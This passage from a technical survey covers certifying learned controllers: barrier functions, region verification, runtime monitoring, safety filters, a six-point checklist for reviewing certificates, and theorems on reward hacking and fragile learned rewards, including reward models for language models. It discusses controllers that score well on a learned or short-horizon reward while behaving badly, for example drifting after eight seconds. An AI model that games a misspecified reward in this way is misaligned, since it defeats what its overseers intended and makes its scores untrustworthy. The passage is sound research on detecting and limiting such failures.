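$B$ may therefore fall towards zero but never below it, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state. For example, if a state $x$ moves with velocity $u$ and there is a wall at $x=-5$, we can use $B=x+5$, and the condition becomes $u\ge-(x+5)$. The state may then approach the wall at a speed of up to 15 when $x=10$, but only up to 1 when $x=-4$.

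Model error reduces the permitted speed. If the true velocity may differ from the predicted one by up to 0.2, the controller has to satisfy $u\ge-(x+5)+0.2$. In general, the designer adds the error in the predicted velocity times the Lipschitz constant of $B$ to the right side of the condition.

A training loss of zero means only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. Hashimoto and colleagues draw new samples during training and add any that violate a condition to the training set. This finds many violations, but others may remain between the samples. Their theorems assume that the conditions hold throughout the region, so another method has to confirm this before the theorems apply to a trained network.

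### Verifying a whole region

A verifier covers every state by dividing the region into boxes and bounding the decrease over each box. Everett describes two ways to bound a network's output. Interval bound propagation encloses the output of each layer in a box, which is fast but gives loose bounds. CROWN, a tighter method, bounds the network's output from above and below by linear functions of its input.

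The linear functions matter especially in a feedback loop because they preserve the connection between the state and the push. Suppose $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $u=-0.618x$. The true next state lies between 0.344 and 0.420. A method that bounds the push separately finds that $u$ lies between $-0.680$ and $-0.556$. It then combines the largest state with the weakest push, and the smallest state with the strongest push, and gets a next state between 0.220 and 0.544. The computed range grows from 0.2 to 0.32 wide, while the true range shrinks to 0.08. After ten steps, the computed range would be about 25 wide. With linear bounds, the verifier subtracts $0.618x$ from the same $x$ and gets the true range.

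If a box is too large for a clear answer, the verifier splits it and tries again. Some methods use simulated runs to choose which boxes to split. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose the region has sides of length 2, the bounds need boxes of side 0.01, and a computer checks a million boxes per second. Checking the whole region takes 0.04 seconds with two state variables, 27 minutes with four, and two years with six. Splitting only where necessary can reduce these times considerably, but exact verification of networks built from the common ReLU units is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

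Every such method also has difficulty at the target, where the decrease shrinks to zero, so no box containing the target can pass a test for a strictly positive decrease. The designer can leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and certify only that the state enters it, or cover the neighbourhood with a separate linear analysis, as Yu, Sun and colleagues do.

To certify the real system and not only the learned model, the verifier should check in each box that the decrease of $V$ under the learned model exceeds $L\,e(x)$. A box without data may fail only because $e$ is large there, so the designer can use such failures to decide where to collect more data.

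### Monitoring and repairing a certificate

A verifier needs equations for the system. For systems that the designer can only run and observe, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger propose monitoring the certificate during those runs. At each reading, their monitor checks whether the state is unsafe and whether any condition on $B$ fails. It estimates $\dot B$ by dividing the change in $B$ between two readings by the time elapsed, and the error shrinks as the readings get closer together.

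Monitoring the certificate gives more information than monitoring the system. A single step on which $V$ rises shows that the proof of stability has failed, whereas no finite run can show that a system will never settle. For safety, a condition on $B$ may fail while the system is still some way from danger. A second monitor estimates the time left before a violation and warns if it is too short.

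The states that triggered warnings become new training data for both the controller and the certificate, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. This raised the safety rate of controllers produced by an existing method on two control tasks for autonomous systems. The monitor observes the real system, so model error does not affect its observations. But it checks only the states that the runs visit, and Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger acknowledge that guaranteeing correctness at every state is impossible without assumptions about the dynamics.

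### High reward without stability

A controller that scores well can still be unstable, so skipping certification is risky. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022) show this in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*. They quote Kalman's 1960 complaint that engineers often assumed, "tacitly and incorrectly", that an optimal controller is stable.

Training usually averages the reward over many versions of a system, so it can produce a controller that is unstable in some of them. For example, suppose the state $x$ changes at a rate of $-x+u$ in one version and $-x+20u$ in another. The controller $u=0.5x$ is stable in the first, where the rate becomes $-0.5x$, but unstable in the second, where it becomes $9x$. If the second version is rare and the training runs are short, its failures hardly lower the average reward.

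Song and colleagues trained a controller to press a simulated peg against surfaces of random stiffness and shape, at a chosen position and force. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The average return looked steady during training, but in tests of 8,000 runs each, the share that ended far from the goal grew to just under half a per cent as training went on. Most of the failed runs oscillated, and some drifted away. At a failure rate of half a per cent, a test of 100 runs would show no failures 61 per cent of the time.

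The drift arose because training runs lasted only 8 seconds. A controller can collect high rewards by holding the peg near the goal for that long, even if it would settle somewhere else afterwards. Tests of 16 seconds revealed the drift. As a partial remedy, Song and colleagues gave the controller the accumulated error as an extra input. If the closed loop is stable and the controller responds to this input in every direction, the system can come to rest only at the goal, because any remaining error keeps changing the input.

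Adding constraints that enforce stability removed all the failures. The average return was also higher, at about $-70$ with the constraints and $-100$ without them. The constrained controller stayed accurate when the time constants changed by up to 50 per cent and the stiffness by up to 100 per cent, while the ordinary one missed the required accuracy in most runs. These results come from a single simulated task, and Song and colleagues do not establish how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

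### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action a learned controller proposes before it reaches the system. The filter predicts the action's effect and, if the action would take the system out of the safe region, replaces it with the nearest safe action. In a related method called shielding, a monitor hands control to a backup controller when the system nears an unsafe state. Unlike the safety filter, shielding requires a backup controller that is already known to be safe.

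The earlier controller $u=-1.9x$ for the linear system takes the state from 10 past a wall at $-5$ in one step. The filter weakens the input from $-19$ to $-15$, so the state stops at the wall. Because the filter does this whatever reward the controller learned, no error in the reward can take the state past the wall.

An error in the model can make the filter allow an unsafe action. If pushes are really 10 per cent stronger than the filter assumes, the push of $-15$ takes the state to $-6.5$. A filter that allows for this error has to limit the push to $-13.6$. The filter also has to look far enough ahead, because an action that is harmless now can make a later collision unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the brakes are 10 per cent weaker than the model predicts, it needs 44.4 metres, so a filter that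 starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle will brake too late.

How much a filter reduces performance depends on how close the best behaviour comes to the limit. At $x=10$ the optimal controller pushes by $-6.18$, which the filter passes unchanged, so performance there is unaffected. If the target is at $-4.9$, just short of the wall, and the model's prediction may be wrong by 0.3, the filter has to keep the predicted state at $-4.7$ or above. This leaves the system 0.2 away from its target and adds about 0.04 to the squared error at every step. The added error shrinks as the model improves and disappears once the prediction error is below 0.1.

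The loss can be much larger when the safe alternatives are poor. If a filter blocks route A because it cannot rule out people in the corridor, the robot takes B and loses 0.2. If the filter also has to block B, the robot loses all 8 units of value. If route C is safe, a filter also does not correct the error of the robot that wrongly gives C a reward of 1.00.

A filter can also invalidate a stability certificate. If an obstacle is directly between a robot and its target, the filter may stop the robot permanently in front of the obstacle, even though the unfiltered controller would have converged to the target. The designer therefore has to certify stability for the controller and filter together, and repeat the check whenever either one changes.

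## Reviewing a finished certificate

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a certificate often sees only a theorem, an error bound and a final figure. The checks below are ordered to save the most work, since later checks are irrelevant if the error bound is bad.

### Six checks

1. Did someone measure the error bound, or assume it? A measured bound comes with a dataset, a source of true values and a confidence level. The check has failed if the bound is a round number with none of these, or if an average error appears in a formula that needs the largest one.
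2. Does the bound cover the states that the new controller will visit? The data usually come from an older controller. The check has failed if nobody has measured the error on the new controller's own runs or limited its density ratio to the old data.
3. Does the conclusion rule anything out? The reviewer should work out the best and worst values that are possible without any analysis. A guarantee that the robot loses at most 12 has failed, because no route is worth more than 10. The reviewer should also look for deductions that appear in the theorem but not in the headline figure.
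4. Is the certified property the one wanted? One test is to imagine that the learned reward is badly wrong and ask whether the certificate would still be valid. The sensor certificate for the robot that wrongly takes route C would be, so it fails for anyone worried about the reward.
5. Is the certified controller the one that will run? Many theorems concern the exact optimum for the learned reward, while training produces a network that only approximates it. The check has failed if no bound connects the two, or if someone compressed the network or added a safety filter after the proof.
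6. What change would void the certificate? Retraining, a longer run, a heavier load or a new sensor may each do so. The check has failed if there is no list of such changes, or if nobody is responsible for watching for them.

### CAROL under review

In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) train controllers for four simulated robots and certify a lower bound on each controller's total reward. Their method, CAROL, protects against sensor errors, modeled as an adversary that can shift every reading by up to a fixed amount at every step. CAROL learns a model of the dynamics and computes the bound inside that model, so the certificate has to account for the model's error.

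The computation uses abstract interpretation, which, like the verifiers in the last section, tracks boxes of states instead of single states. In a two-step example from the paper, the state starts at 1 and the action equals the sensor reading. The reward is state plus action, and the next state is the same sum plus noise that averages zero. With exact readings, the expected rewards are 2 and 4, for a total of 6. If each reading may be off by 0.5, the first action is at least 0.5 and the first reward at least 1.5. The second state is then at least 1.5, the second action at least 1 and the second reward at least 2.5, so the certified total is 4.

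That example treats the dynamics as known. With a learned model, CAROL widens the predicted state and reward at every step by the model's error bound $\varepsilon_E$. If $\varepsilon_E$ were 0.1 in the example, the two rewards would be at least 1.4 and 2.2, and the certified total would fall to 3.6.

The error bound itself holds only with probability $1-\delta_E$ for each prediction. Let $\hat R$ be the average of the box bounds over $N$ sampled runs of $T$ steps. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true reward under the worst sensor errors is at least

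$$\hat R-\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}}-\big(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\big)\,C$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the box bound between runs. The constant $C$ limits how much the box bound can overstate the reward when the model's error exceeds $\varepsilon_E$. It is proportional to the largest error the model can ever make, and it contains $(L_EL_\pi)^T$, where $L_E$ and $L_\pi$ limit how steeply the model and the controller respond to their inputs. If the product $L_EL_\pi$ is 2, $C$ grows about a thousandfold between 10 and 20 steps.

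The theorem also assumes that the noise in the dynamics is normally distributed, independent across state variables, and unaffected by the state or action, and that the reward function has limited steepness.

To their credit, Yang and colleagues measured $\varepsilon_E$. They trained the model on 80 per cent of the data, tested it on the rest, and used the error level at 90 per cent confidence. But the theorem requires that confidence at every state and action, and a test on held-out data gives it only on average over the data. The proof also multiplies the confidence by 90 per cent at each step, so it falls to 35 per cent after 10 steps and 12 per cent after 20. Even this multiplication is valid only if the 90 per cent holds at each step regardless of what happened before.

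Whether the model's training data cover the states the finished controller visits depends on which model the certificate uses. CAROL's own model learns from the controller's runs during training, so its data include states like those the finished controller visits. To compare CAROL fairly with other methods, Yang and colleagues trained five more models on data from random controllers. A robot that moves at random rarely reaches the states that a robot that runs well does, so the measured error may not apply in those states.

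The certified figures appear as bar charts of $\hat R/T$, the box bound per step, averaged over 25 starting states. The bars omit the theorem's two deductions. At 95 per cent confidence, the sampling deduction alone is 0.89 standard deviations of the box bound. Readers cannot calculate the other deduction because the paper gives no values for the constants in $C$.

Even without the deductions, the useful horizon is short. A full run has 1,000 steps, but CAROL's bounds became poor at 10 steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, and at 20 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Its certified rewards were still higher than those of its base algorithm, MBPO, and of two other robust training methods.

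When Yang and colleagues set the model error to zero, the certified values were higher but still declined in nearly the same way over longer horizons. The exception was Walker2d, a walking robot, which kept a reasonable bound. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the sensor errors and the growing boxes, and a better model would not prevent it. The values computed with zero model error certify the controller only in the learned model.

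An extension of the theorem to discrete states shows why the third check is worth doing by hand. The printed bound deducts $T(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, the entire range of possible total rewards, so it can never guarantee more than the worst possible outcome. It omits the factor $1-(1-\delta_E)^T$, which appears in the proof. With that factor restored, the bound still deducts 88 per cent of the range at 20 steps and 90 per cent confidence.

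The paper also reports ordinary test results, which a hurried reader could mistake for certified figures. The table gives average total rewards over 100 full runs, where "attacked" means with harmful sensor errors chosen by one particular method.

| Robot | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked | MBPO, attacked | Better of two other robust methods, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,290 | 3,201 | 2,874 | 3,214 |
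| Ant | 5,697 | 5,362 | 406 | 5,327 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,822 | 3,962 | 2,315 | 3,410 |
| Walker2d | 3,784 | 3,774 | 3,617 | 4,444 |

These are good results, but a stronger attack might do more damage. The attacks also shift sensor readings by up to 0.05 or 0.075, depending on the robot, while the main certificates allow only 1/255, or about 0.004.

The certified property suits a buyer who worries about sensor errors. The certificate treats the simulator's reward as the true objective, so it doesn't protect against a badly chosen reward. CAROL does well on the fifth check because the verifier bounds the trained network itself, in the deterministic form that Yang and colleagues tested. Retraining the controller or changing the robot would invalidate the certificate. A reviewer could accept it as strong evidence about a few steps in the learned model, but not as a guaranteed minimum reward for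 a full run.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) certify total reward under different assumptions in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*. They look for a function $h$ of the state that never exceeds the next reward plus the expected value of $h$ one step later. Summing this over a run shows that the expected total reward from $s_0$ is at least $h(s_0)-K'$, where $K'$ is the largest value of $h$ at the end of a run. The method also limits how often the reward falls far below its average. But it requires known dynamics, a known reward and random sensor noise from a known distribution, so it doesn't cover errors from a learned model.

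The printed definition scores each step using the action for the clean reading, but the system that Zhi and colleagues describe earns its reward for the action it takes on the noisy one. If the reward depends on the action, the two totals differ, and the reviewer needs to ask which one the software bounds.

### The unhackability theorem

A designer may claim more than a bounded loss by saying that a controller that scores higher on the learned reward never scores lower on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is almost never true. They call two rewards hackable over a set of controllers if the rewards rank some pair of controllers in the set in strictly opposite orders.

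The theorem applies to any system with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. The reward must depend only on the current step, and controllers must not use memory. The set of controllers must contain an open set, meaning some controller together with every controller whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the controllers in the set identically or if one of them gives every controller in the set the same value.

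A small error in the learned reward can reverse the ranking of two policies, even if it leaves the order of the actions unchanged. In the robot example, the true rewards for A, B and C are 0.80, 0.78 and 0, as before. Suppose the learned rewards are 0.80, 0.77 and 0, which put the actions in the same order. Always taking B has a true value of 7.80, while taking A 97 per cent of the time and C otherwise has a true value of 7.76. Under the learned reward, these values become 7.70 and 7.76, so the second policy ranks higher.

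In the geometric picture, controllers are points and rewards are directions. If two rewards point in different directions, some step raises one and lowers the other. An open set of controllers always contains such a step, because from any point in the set there is room for a small step in every direction.

Limiting the search to good controllers does not rule out a misranking, because the set of all controllers within some distance of the best value contains an open set. So do the set of nearly deterministic controllers and the set of controllers within a KL budget of a reference that gives every action some probability. A KL penalty therefore can't rule out a misranking, though it may limit the damage from one.

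Restricting the robot to a finite list of controllers can avoid this problem. If the robot must choose A, B or C without randomising, the learned rewards above never misrank two options. A cruder reward of 1, 1 and 0 never misranks them either, but it treats A and B as equal, so the robot may still choose B and lose 0.2. Skalse and colleagues claimed that every finite list with at least two different behaviours has a reward that is informative and unhackable without ranking everything as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, which is that the controllers' occupancies must not all lie on one line. The occupancies of two controllers always lie on a line, and a reward that distinguishes the two controllers either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

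A finite list makes a safe reward possible, but someone still has to check the particular reward that was learned. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which rooms to clean out of three. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a learned reward of 1 for each room never misranks two plans. If the third room is worth 3, the learned reward wrongly ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the third alone, since the first two are worth only 2.5 together.

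The other option is to tolerate small misrankings. Suppose every controller's value error is at most $B$, and the true and learned rewards rank two controllers in opposite orders. The true gap between their values plus the learned gap equals the sum of their two value errors, up to the signs of the errors, so the total is at most $2B$. At least one of the gaps is therefore at most $B$. With the learned rewards above, $B$ is 0.1, and the gaps are 0.04 and 0.06.

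*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same idea for learned models. It first proves that the impossibility carries over: on any set of controllers that contains an open set, two transition models that rank controllers differently must also rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one model makes all controllers equal. Finite lists are less help here than they are for rewards, since the paper has an example where no informative, unexploitable pair of models exists. It then asks when no pair of controllers can have both gaps above $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a model that misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability per step, this holds if the effective horizon is at most

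$$\frac{1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The result comes from Lobel and Parr's tight bound and is also tight. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps, so a discount factor of 0.9 is acceptable. At 0.99, the same model allows misrankings of about 50 out of a possible 100.

A reviewer should not read $\varepsilon$ as a limit on regret. Suppose the true rewards for A and B are 0.80 and 0.70, and the learned ones are 0.749 and 0.750. The robot prefers B by 0.01 in predicted value and loses 1.0 in true value. Under the definition, this pair is harmless for any $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 or more, because one of the two gaps is at most $\varepsilon$. A claim about losses needs the regret bound of $2B$.

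The theorem is also easy to overstate in the other direction, because it proves only that a misranked pair exists, and training may never come near that pair. The robot with learned rewards of 0.80, 0.77 and 0 takes A if it optimises fully, and so has no regret. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a controller in a safe setting, then validating that controller before deployment.

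### When a new controller trains on an old reward

Validating one controller does not validate the reward that trained it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a controller while learning its reward from comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, and simulated those comparisons using a known true reward. They then froze the learned reward, trained a new controller on it from scratch, and scored that controller with the true reward.

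One HalfCheetah experiment varied how long the original controller trained between rounds of comparisons and kept the number of comparisons the same. It used ten learned rewards per setting and trained five new controllers on each. When the original controllers trained longer, they did better but the new controllers did worse. At 8 million training steps, nearly all the comparisons involved good behaviour, while at 1 million they covered the whole range. This probably explains the result, because a new controller starts out behaving badly and a reward learned mostly from good behaviour gives it little guidance on how to improve.

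A smaller experiment, with two rooms joined by a doorway and a true reward for staying in the inner room, shows the mechanism more clearly. The original controllers mostly stayed in the inner room, so the data contained little about the outer room, where the reward networks sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards. With a single network, some new controllers did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward. With the average of five networks, every new controller did at least as well as its original, probably because averaging reduced the false high predictions. The original controllers performed about the same either way, so testing them would not have revealed the difference.

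These failures invalidate the coverage check. A new controller also belongs on the list of changes that void a certificate, because it visited different states on its way to a solution even though the learned reward stayed the same. Averaging five networks solved the problem in one small environment, but it gives no error bound. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helped in their simple tasks may not help at larger scale. They also did not clearly see the effect of longer training in their small environments.

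Accurate labels alone do not prevent such failures. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted rewards directly to the true values along an expert's runs in gridworlds and Atari games. The learned rewards often relied on coincidences in the images that would not hold in changed surroundings. In one case, though, a second goal block distorted the reward's output and a controller trained on that reward still behaved well.

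One remedy is to collect new labels on the new controller's runs. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a reward that a person wrote. In each round they train a controller on the current reward, collect preferences between its runs and those of a reference controller, and update the correction. Where the written reward ranked two runs wrongly, they favor lowering the reward of the worse run, since most known failures come from rewards that are too high. On a set of control tasks known for reward hacking, the method did at least as well as the alternatives with far fewer preferences.

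This improves coverage but does not produce an error bound. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on the regret accumulated during learning, for a variant of the method in small problems where the true return is linear in known features. A reviewer would still have to measure the final reward's error, and measure it again after every further round of repair.

### Reward models for language models

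With language models, the coverage problem can arise within a single training run, because the model's answers change as it learns. Ono and colleagues recorded a small reward model's accuracy falling on the language model's own answers, a decline that a test on the original preference data would have missed. McKinney and colleagues cite an earlier finding, by Bai and colleagues in 2022, that a reward model predicted human preferences less well among the answers it scored highest.

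The check on the source of the bound also fails. The disagreement among reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* does not bound their error, and Ono and colleagues chose the error level for their radius instead of measuring it.

None of this work bounds a reward model's error on every possible answer. *Pointwise or Pairwise* and *LatentCP-DPO* don't either, since their bounds hold only on average or with a stated probability. The range of the scores always gives a worst-case bound, but a vacuous one. For example, if all scores lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1.

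A better bound on the reward model's error would be hard to get. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so testing can cover almost none of them. Extrapolating between tested answers requires a limit on how fast the true reward changes, but it can change sharply, since adding the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a dangerous one. A network verifier can bound the reward model's output over a set of inputs, but there is no formula for human judgement to compare that output with. The mirror-world argument of Everitt and colleagues also applies unless we assume something about how the human judgements themselves may be wrong.

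A certificate can bound the reward model's average error if the language model stays close to a fixed base model. Suppose people score 10,000 random answers from the base model on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward model's average error on them is 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average error over all of the base model's answers is at most 0.022, with 95 per cent confidence. Picking the best of ten answers makes each answer at most ten times as likely, so the average error on the selected answers is at most 0.22.

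That bound passes the first three checks, although 0.22 is a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound does not limit the error on any single answer, so it fails the fourth check if one bad answer can do serious harm. Changing the base model or the mix of prompts, choosing among more than ten answers, or training the language model on the reward model's scores would void it.
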